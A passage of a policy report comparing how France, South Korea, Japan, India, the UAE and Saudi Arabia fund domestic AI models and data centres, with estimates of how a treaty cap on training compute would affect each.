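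Surveys of known data centres leave an even smaller share of computing power for the six states. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses 482 existing clusters from Epoch AI's data, gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8%. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the whole European Union below 5%, so France's share must also be below 5%.

Some rankings place the Gulf states far higher. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the UAE with compute equal to 23.1 million H100s, second only to the United States, and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. France has 2.4 million. The UAE figure cannot describe working machines:

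- The whole world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which came out in May 2026.
- Voronoi (2025) sets the UAE's total against only about 188,000 chips. Each would have to do the work of more than 120 H100s.
- TRG Datacenters lists 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity for the UAE. IDCA's *Global Data Center Report (2026)* (2026) ranks Japan fifth in the world for data centres of every kind with 1.7 gigawatts, so the UAE must be using less than that.

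The most likely explanation is that the ranking counts planned sites at full size. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts the combined capacity of more than 60 of the world's largest sites, including those still under construction, at about 12 million H100s in July 2026. TRG Datacenters gives the UAE alone about twice that.

The compute ranking, which includes planned sites, reverses the order of the states' models by quality. The UAE has nearly ten times as much existing and planned compute as France, but France has the better model. Japan uses more data-centre power than any of the other five states, but it ranks below all of them when planned AI sites are counted.

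These shares also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country's share would halve if it bought no chips for seven months.

A country does not necessarily control the chips on its territory. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) record what a country's companies supply separately from what happens on its territory, and warn that neither establishes government control. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam's companies hold one position, and its territory hosts four.

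The six states own less AI compute than the data centres within their borders suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes the compute owned by Chinese companies, other American companies and every owner in the six states. Epoch AI warns that its data misses some owners, so the exact split is uncertain.

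### The six states ranked

The ranking by model probably matters most for the lock-in argument. A cap stops a developer from training its next model, but a data centre in Abu Dhabi could still earn money by running existing models. If so, France has the most to lose, and its government should be the most hostile to a cap near the level of French models.

The table measures models by the Intelligence Index and hosted compute by the TRG Datacenters figures, which include planned sites. It omits ownership because the available totals do not give separate figures for the six states. A dash means that a figure is missing, not that the country has no large model.

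| State | Best domestic model | Largest domestic training run | Hosted compute in 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1st: 26 points, more than 3 months behind and probably more than 6 | About 10^25 FLOP (rough estimate) | 4th: 2.4 million |
| South Korea | Below France in October; exact rank unknown | – | 3rd: 5.1 million |
| Japan | Below France in October; exact rank unknown | – | 6th: under 1.2 million |
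| India | Below France in October; exact rank unknown | – | 5th: 1.2 million |
| UAE | Below France in October; exact rank unknown | – | 1st: 23.1 million |
| Saudi Arabia | Below France in October; exact rank unknown | – | 2nd: 7.2 million |

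## National model programs in France, South Korea, Japan and India

France, South Korea, Japan and India all put public money into domestic AI models, but they support developers in different ways. France relies on one private company. South Korea runs a contest that eliminates teams round by round. Japan spread small subsidies over many developers and has since put far more money into a single consortium. India assembles a pool of chips and rents them to its developers at a discount.

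The programs' aims also matter to the lock-in argument, because a government that mainly wants better factory robots or a Tamil chatbot would lose little from a cap on frontier models.

### France: one private company

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and private investors have funded most of its growth. ASML led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 that valued the company at €11.7 billion. A year later, Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round that valued it at more than €21 billion. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, no European technology company has completed a larger equity round.

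Some of that money is public. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank and an existing shareholder, took part in the latest round. The government's indirect stake, mentioned in eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), is presumably held through Bpifrance. The Scaleup Europe Fund, worth roughly €5 billion, co-led the round. The European Commission set up the fund so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). Luxembourg also bought shares, as did Nvidia, Mistral's main chip supplier.

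The French government's own AI budget is small by comparison. In June 2026 the government announced €655 million of investment, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard* (2026) calls derisory next to the hundreds of billions that Americans are spending. The sum is less than a quarter of what Mistral raised three months later, and Mistral would not have received all of it.

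Mistral buys its own chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and it had already committed €1.2 billion to a site in Sweden. If used only for training, a full Bruyères site could support a training run more than three times as large as Large 4's.

In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European chip capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal gives Mistral a second business, renting out computing power. A cap on training would not affect that business, so Mistral has somewhat less to lose from a cap than a company that only sells its own models.

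France's other contribution is electricity. Nandlall argues in *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints* that the government offered investors steady nuclear power that was cheaper than at most American sites, ready-to-build land (including the grounds of retired power stations), and the president's personal attention. The Japanese group SoftBank plans to spend up to €75 billion on 5 gigawatts of capacity in France, starting with €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts by 2031. The French treasury contributed almost nothing to these deals or to the earlier €109 billion of pledges.

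Nandlall objects that the capital and the chips are mostly foreign, so France has gained a place in the supply chain but has not yet captured much of the profit. SoftBank's data centres will not improve Mistral's models unless Mistral rents space in them. Foreign money is still arriving, and Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026) put Nvidia's European investments at almost $10 billion in October.

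Relying on one company also ties the program to French politics. France elects a new president in April 2027, and the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen was ahead in the polls in November. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was asked that month how the company would fare under Le Pen. He denied that it was Emmanuel Macron's personal project and said he expected European support to continue whoever won. Mistral is preparing to list its shares, though not in 2026. A listing would make it less dependent on any one government's goodwill.

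### The European gigafactories

France also has a claim on a European program. The Commission's InvestAI plan is supposed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories. These are data centres with around 100,000 advanced processors each, about seven times as many as Mistral ordered for Bruyères. Nandlall expects four or five of them, but by November 2026 the plan was for seven, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Split across seven sites, €20 billion comes to less than €3 billion each, so private partners would have to supply much of the money.

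The EU has had a legal basis for the sites since January 2026, when it amended its regulation on shared supercomputers. European-led consortia must run the sites and may not buy from vendors that the EU considers high-risk. The EU receives a share of the computing time, which it can pass on to start-ups. Companies and institutions in 16 member states had submitted 76 proposals in response to the call for interest.

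The main obstacle is money, because funding for the gigafactories depends on how much of the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 goes to competitiveness, and member states disagree about that. The plan had still not properly started when the 27 leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first summit on AI. Electricity prices are another obstacle, since European industry pays roughly twice the American price, though French nuclear power should make a French site cheaper to run than most.

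The delay to the gigafactories matters less to Mistral than to a smaller French start-up hoping to challenge it, because Mistral can borrow against its own revenue. At the current pace, such a start-up will have to wait until the end of the decade for the gigafactories.

### South Korea: a contest with eliminations

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT began its contest in June 2025 to produce a domestic model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry picked five teams, lent them chips, and planned to eliminate teams at regular intervals until two were left. The teams remaining after each round would get more chips, which would concentrate resources on the strongest developers without officials choosing a winner at the start.

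The first cut, in January 2026, removed teams led by NC AI and Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company. The start-up Motif Technologies then joined through an extra selection round. The second evaluation, on 18 August, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user reviews (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It eliminated Motif and left LG AI Research, the telecoms company SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

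Motif objected to its elimination and asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores. Its model, Motif 3, had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The ministry defended its scoring weights, and the same three teams were still in the contest in October.

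The published averages help explain how the strongest model on the index could finish last. The best and worst teams on benchmarks were only 4 points apart in that category, although their index scores were 16 apart. The gap between best and worst was 2.4 points in the expert reviews and 5 points in the user reviews, which had the widest gap even though they carried the fewest points. A team that led the benchmarks by 4 points could therefore still lose up to 7.4 points in the other two categories.

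The ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif had outstanding technology but did worse on usability. SK Telecom earned credit for large commercial deployments, and Upstage for its links with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. These criteria gave both firms an advantage over Motif, a young company with few customers. They might be the right criteria for choosing a supplier of public services, but they are a strange way to get to 95% of the frontier.

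Motif's result also casts doubt on France's first place among the six states. The ministry said in August that Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China. In October Artificial Analysis gave that position to Mistral's Large 4, whose preview had scored 38. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, or one of the claims may be wrong. If the scores are on the same scale, South Korea has a clearly better model than France, and Upstage's model is about level with France's. South Korea would then have the most to lose of the six states from a cap near its own level, and its government has stopped supporting Motif.

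The surviving models are large. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). LG said it had to expand its model, K-EXAONE 2.0, because small models alone could not close the gap with the big American companies. Upstage plans to add more Asian languages to Solar Open2.

Chips were scarce from the start. The ministry gave each team about 768 in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 Nvidia B200s in the second half. Mistral trained Large 4 on nearly four times as many. The Korean companies can add their own chips, but the state's chips alone would not have kept any of them near the frontier.

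### South Korea's second program

By late September the government was questioning its own contest. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards. Reports followed that the ministry might cancel the final round (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Officials cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos, previewed in April 2026, as evidence of how fast the leaders were moving. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, was unconvinced because American and Chinese models had already been advancing when the contest began.

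The ministry kept the contest and announced a frontier project alongside it. Under the main terms reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in 2027, mostly to obtain 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Another 800 billion won is for training data, and companies must match the public money. The state will buy shares instead of awarding grants, so that the public gets part of any return.

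South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has budgeted 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). That is about $285,000 a chip, so the budget must also cover servers, networking and probably running costs. The data budget should pay for about a trillion tokens of high-quality text and other material. The ministry's whole AI budget for 2027 is 9.4 trillion won, up 84% on the year before.

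Bae told a parliamentary committee on 23 October that the ministry had first planned to give the frontier work to the contest's two winners. But each contestant was receiving about 1,000 chips and the new project would provide at least 10,000, so officials expected accusations of favouritism and decided to hold a separate open call. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reports that the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha made the accusation anyway. Park put the total capital at 16 trillion won (about $12 billion), including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that giving a single company that much would create a monopoly through favouritism. Park also suspected that the government would pressure firms to invest.

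Even $12 billion is only a little more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In an interview transcript published in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026), Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. The target is a model close to China's best open ones, the best of which was about three months behind the leading public models in early December. South Korea is therefore aiming for third place with spending that is, by its own standards, at frontier scale.

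The two programs now compete for attention. Ministers still want to finish the contest, but its last round has been delayed from the end of 2026 to February 2027, and the frontier project should begin a month later. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that the country needs both. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and ministries to drop the contest's models as soon as a better Korean one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest was also a frontier project when it started, and asks the government to specify a target level and a deadline, because the frontier will be higher next year.

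The ministry originally promised each of the two finalists 1,000 chips throughout 2027. Ryu has said the finalists may either join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries. In October, the ministry was still considering whether to support them as before. It had not decided whether to create a special company for the frontier project or whether to let foreigners invest in it.

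Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's draft and added 10.3 trillion elsewhere (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*), so the final sum for the frontier project may differ from 4.7 trillion won. The ministry had planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

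South Korea has also given its domestic models some guaranteed users. Under a scheme called AI for Everyone, consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and the telecoms company KT will offer chatbots and agents to the whole population. The scheme's 2027 budget of 250 billion won includes renting about 2,000 B200 chips, enough to serve 10 million users a day. That is twice as many chips as each team had for training in the second half of 2026. The first state-backed services built on domestic models should open on December 15, according to the Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

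The government also buys chips outside these programs. Nandlall notes that it committed to securing 10,000 within a year so that a national computing centre could open early, and that public and private plans together now cover more than 250,000. According to Nandlall, the government is moving quickly because grant programs follow the budget calendar, and chips go out of date faster than that. A ministry that takes two years to award a subsidy will be paying for an old generation of hardware.

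### Japan: many small grants, then one large one

Japan's industry ministry and its technology funding agency, NEDO, launched GENIAC (the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) in February 2024 for developers who had the skills to train a model but could not afford the computing time. Companies and universities proposed models, and the scheme subsidised the compute for roughly six months. Nandlall describes the subsidy as conditional on delivery milestones. The first round supported 10 projects, the second 20 and the third 24.

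The scheme quickly produced a good number of usable models. Preferred Elements trained PLaMo-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model for Japanese and English. The National Institute of Informatics led work on an open Japanese model with 172 billion parameters, and a team at the University of Tokyo built one called Tanuki. Other developers used the money for narrower purposes, such as self-driving cars or business documents.

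None of these came close to the frontier, and the scheme's design made that unlikely. Splitting the budget among 24 projects gave many engineers experience training a model, but no project got enough chips to train a very large one. Although the scheme suited building up a domestic industry, it had no natural way to turn its best participant into a rival of OpenAI.

The ministry changed course on 30 June 2026, when it awarded 387.3 billion yen to a project for a domestic model that can control robots (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project*, 2026). Noetra, a new company led by SoftBank, is developing the model. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) puts the total at up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, with funding after the first award dependent on progress. Japan has kept the milestones, but about 39% of the maximum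 funding comes before Noetra has released a model.

Noetra has 44 corporate backers, including Sony, NEC and Honda (蕃新聞, *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！*, 2026). It started work in July. *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) reports plans for 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The chips will go to a computing site in Sakai, near Osaka, that should be complete in 2028. Noetra intends to publish a first model in the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and then extend it to images and sound. By 2030 it wants a system that understands and predicts physical surroundings well enough to run factory machines, robots and vehicles.

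The backers are contributing data that is hard to buy. Japanese manufacturers have decades of it from their own production lines, and most has never been on the public web, where American laboratories could download it. Noetra also plans joint research with 13 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the Institute of Science Tokyo. It will offer its models widely to Japanese companies, which could train them further on their own data without sending it abroad.

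Having 44 shareholders could also be a weakness. Honda wants better cars and Sony has other interests, and both may hesitate to pool their most valuable data with competitors. The program is too young to have stalled, and its first real test will be the model due by March. If that model is poor, the ministry will have to decide whether to withhold money from a consortium that includes much of Japanese industry, which would be far harder than dropping one of 24 small projects.

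### India: a shared pool of chips

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Its largest component is compute. Private data-centre companies supply most of the chips, bidding to join an approved list and renting them out by the hour. The mission pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, and start-ups, universities and public bodies can apply.

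The first tender, in January 2025, secured 18,693 chips, nearly twice the original target of 10,000. By late 2025 the pool had more than 38,000, at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. The chips were of many types and belonged to many providers, so nobody could run a single training job across all of them. But a laboratory that needed 50 chips for a month could rent them cheaply, a service that neither the French nor the Korean program was set up to provide.

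Developers of large models applied separately. The mission chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, in April 2025 and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. It added three more start-ups in May and eight organisations in September, for a total of twelve. The largest award, 9.9 billion rupees (about $110 million), went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which aimed to reach a trillion parameters. Others worked on speech, health or engineering. Sarvam 105B is the best-known result so far.

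Spending started slowly. The government budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the mission in the fiscal year to March 2025, but cut that to 1.7 billion in its revised estimate. It then budgeted 20 billion for the following year. Tenders took time, and the mission could only pay subsidies on chips in use.

In February 2026 G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer (8 × 10^18 operations a second) in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras and an Emirati university. Joshi (2026) explains in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that Emirati capital will fund the machine, that it will contribute to the IndiaAI Mission, and that Indian rules will govern it, including the requirement to store data inside the country. The two governments formalised the deal in May, during Narendra Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi. India thus gains computing power without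 paying for it, but will rely on a second foreign partner as well as on American chips.

### How the four designs compare

The programs differ mostly in how early they concentrate their resources. France did so first, because investors had picked Mistral before the state became seriously involved. This saved time but left the government with no obvious replacement if Mistral fails or is sold to a foreign buyer.

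A contest guards against backing the wrong company, but the Korean one left each contestant with few chips while the leading AI developers were extending their lead. When the ministry asked the contestants whether giving each of them more chips would be enough, they said that competing at the frontier would require a pooled effort. Ryu admitted that elimination had also stigmatized companies, and Motif's case suggests that this can happen to a developer whose model is better than the winners'.

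Japan and South Korea both started by dividing support among several developers, and in 2026 each decided to put a much larger sum into a single project with private co-investors. India has moved least toward concentrating support in this way, although the award to BharatGen suggests some movement. India's pool is the hardest of the four programs to judge by a single model, since many small users may matter more to the economy than one large one.

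The chips in each program set a rough limit on the models it could train. The table assumes a two-month run, 40% efficiency and 16-bit arithmetic, as in the estimate for Mistral's Large 4. It also treats Nvidia's Rubin chips as no faster than its Blackwell chips, so the figures for the Korean frontier project and Noetra are probably too low.

| Program | Chips | Possible two-month training run |
|---|---|---|
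| South Korea's contest, per team, late 2026 | about 1,000 B200 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| India, Sarvam's allocation, 2025 | 4,096 H100 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| India, Emirati-funded supercomputer | 8 exaflops in total | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| France, Mistral Large 4, 2026 | about 3,800 Grace Blackwell | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| South Korea's frontier project, 2027 | 10,000 Vera Rubin | at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Japan, Noetra, 2028 | 27,500 Rubin | at least 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

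These figures are capacities, and a developer may never use all of its chips for one training run. Sarvam, for instance, had several models to train. The figure for the Indian supercomputer also depends on its 8 exaflops referring to 16-bit arithmetic.

Every program in the table could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. India's program and the current French models would fit well under a cap of 10^26. The Korean frontier project's first large run would come close to that higher cap, or pass it if Rubin chips are twice as fast as Blackwell. Noetra would exceed it in theory, even though Japan has the least interest of the four countries in building the world's best chatbot.

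### What each government says it wants

Of the four governments, only South Korea's has a program with "frontier" in its name. Bae says the program is needed to respond to cyberattacks and to solve problems that earlier models could not, and Ryu calls the future model a national security and strategic asset. In September Bae also wrote that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could grow much wider. A similar fear underlies the lock-in argument, although a cap that stopped only the leaders would narrow this gap.

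The older Korean contest now has a more modest purpose. Bae describes it as a way to spread AI through industry and the public sector, with models designed with cost, speed and security in mind as well as ability. A cap at 10^26 would barely affect that work.

France's aims are less clear. In the statement on its latest funding round, Mistral promises more frontier research and more compute for training powerful models. It also argues that customers used to ask who could build the most powerful model and now ask how to use AI without giving up control of it. Mistral defines that control as data that stays inside the organisation, models the customer can modify, private computing power, and systems the customer can audit. A company could offer all of this with a model a year behind the best. Macron's government has likewise talked mostly about independence from American suppliers.

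Japan's industry ministry wants AI that controls machines, a field in which Japan thinks it can still lead. Noetra's president presents the company as a third option beside the American and Chinese systems. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). It hopes to win over 30% of a world robot market that it expects to be worth 60 trillion yen by then. Because its workforce is shrinking, Japan has reason to want those robots whatever happens in frontier AI. If a cap covered all training compute, Japan would probably ask for an exemption for robotics before it objected to the cap itself.

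The official slogan of India's AI mission is to make AI in India and make it work for India. In practice this means building models for Indian languages, often used by voice, for people who may not read English or type easily. The largest American models are improving in those languages too, so an Indian model is worth having only if it is cheaper or better suited to public services. Under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, an Indian developer could still train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, which might be enough for many such services. The trillion-parameter model BharatGen plans would be much harder to train within that cap.

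Judging by these aims, South Korea would lose the most from a cap set near the level of its next model, followed by France. Japan's risk depends mainly on whether a cap would cover robot models, and India's depends mainly on whether the cap would be as low as 10^24.

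## AI investment and data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia started with sovereign wealth funds, cheap energy and empty desert, whereas France and South Korea already had companies that could train large models, and their governments looked for ways to get them more chips. The two Gulf states offer money, energy and land to American companies in return for chips, rent and access to models. They act more as investors in frontier AI companies and hosts for their data centres than as competitors. Both also train their own models, on a much smaller scale.

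### Stargate UAE, from funding to tenants

The largest deal is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled in May 2025. G42, an AI group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, is building it. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OODA Loop's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* reports that G42 is paying for the buildings, and EnterpriseAM reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster.

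The UAE has also promised to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for each dollar it puts into the Abu Dhabi campus (Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025)). If Emirati investors paid for all of Stargate UAE, they would spend $60 billion in total, including the matching investment. Washington approved the first chip exports only after the UAE had made concrete plans for this reciprocal investment, according to The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*.

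The UAE's contribution includes ten square miles of land and nuclear, solar and gas power. Running nonstop at 5 gigawatts, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the full campus's consumption at a quarter of the country's current demand. The UAE and US governments also promote the location because nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of it (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). Being close to users makes a model respond faster but does not help with training, so the location is mainly an advantage for inference.

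The UAE needs American permission to import the chips. A draft agreement from May 2025 would have let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027 (Malay Mail, 2025). G42 would have received 100,000 a year, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would have received the rest. An Nvidia GB300 chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the full allowance would use about 1 gigawatt of additional capacity each year. At that rate, the chips would fill the whole campus in about five years.

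A finished campus would therefore hold about 2.5 million chips of that generation, equivalent to about 6 million H100s. TRG Datacenters puts the UAE's total at nearly four times that H100 figure.

Actual licences have been smaller and slower to arrive. The first covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, all for American operators and none for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The Commerce Department did not authorise G42 to buy chips until November 2025, when it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Those would need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the 200 megawatts planned for Stargate UAE's first phase.

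It is unclear how much of the campus is left for national use. The only available figure, one-fifth, comes from a draft about chips. The launch announcement reserves the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and the latter presumably include G42's own cloud subsidiary, Core42. For most residents, national use will mean ChatGPT. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* to enable it nationwide, which Axios reported as a paid Plus subscription for the entire population.

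### The conditions on the chips

In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. It also promised measures against diversion, meaning the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers, and stricter identity checks on customers who rent computing power. The November 2025 authorisations covered G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The statement gave no details of these requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publicising them as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf.

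The known conditions concern who uses the chips and where they end up. None of them limits the size of a training run.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the controls on the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who may now receive advanced AI chips there:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, need no licence. State-owned companies do not share this exemption.
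- G42 and Core42 need no licence until 6 April 2027. To keep that status afterwards, they must either become American companies or apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI need no licence for their Emirati sites. Anthropic is not on the list.
- MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, still needs licences, but the department intends to review its applications favourably.

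According to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026), G42 executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. A sale would bring in capital and help G42 secure chips after the April deadline. It would also give American companies control of the company at the centre of the Emirati program, which is unusual for a national champion. The government could still import chips through its own agencies.

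The export rule that favours MGX is also politically vulnerable. The fund had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule (ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). A later administration could reverse the rule, which is a real risk for the investors because a data centre takes years to pay for itself.

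### Falcon and the university's models

Abu Dhabi was developing large AI models before it had the campus. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models in the world. The institute trained the model, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the ceiling in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

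The institute then turned to smaller models. The Falcon models it released in 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters, which makes them cheap to run but leaves them well short of the frontier. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has its own series, K2. In September 2025 it released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Cutting ties with China evidently did not rule out using Chinese weights. In December the university released a 70-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch.

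A shortage of chips no longer explains why these models are small. Under the assumptions used for Mistral's Large 4, the 35,000 GB300s that the US government authorised for G42 could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in two months. That is almost fifty times the compute used to train Falcon 180B, and more than the estimate for Japan's Noetra in 2028. The UAE probably has too few engineers who have trained models at that scale, and G42 can earn a more certain income by renting the chips out.

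If Abu Dhabi used the data centres for one large training run, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would limit that run, though it would hardly affect the current Falcon and K2 models.

### Humain and the Saudi plan

Saudi Arabia moved later than the UAE and gave most of the work to one company, Humain, which its Public Investment Fund, worth about $900 billion, set up in May 2025. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. The kingdom's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, about a quarter of Humain's 2030 target.

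The chip orders show a similar gap. In November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day, it received authorisation for up to 35,000, about 6% of that number (Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Elon Musk also announced that his company xAI would partner with Humain on a 500-megawatt data centre, which would need several times as many chips as were authorised.

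By the end of August 2026, Humain was serving customers in the kingdom and abroad on systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival (TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). In October it announced a further program with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. The first phase is due in late 2026 and the large deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That leaves about 40% for Humain's other customers, Saudi or foreign. This is a larger share than G42 would have had under the Emirati draft, but of a much smaller total.

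Saudi funding is tighter than the announcements suggest. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state money. Humain is preparing to list its shares, which its chief executive aims to do in 2029, and wants to raise $2.5 billion from other investors for data centres.

In November Humain also signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies reads this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. A more cautious reading is that Humain can build substations without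 knowing how many chips it will get, because substations last for decades and do not need an American licence.

Humain's domestic model is Allam, which the Saudi data and AI authority originally developed. The authority made several early versions by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic text. Humain launched a chatbot on a 34-billion-parameter version in August 2025 and has since added office software and its own line of computers (Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026)). A cap would matter far more to Humain's tenants than to Allam, because even under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, Humain could train a 34-billion-parameter model from scratch on almost 5 trillion tokens.

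| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | G42 | Humain |
| Largest announced plan | 5 GW | More than 6 GW by 2034 |
| Next capacity due | 200 MW in 2026 | Up to 84 MW, in phases from late 2026 |
| Chips authorised for that company in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| Export status in late 2026 | G42 exempt from licensing until April 2027 | No equivalent exemption |
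| Main American tenants, current or planned | OpenAI and Oracle | xAI and an unnamed customer |

### The war with Iran

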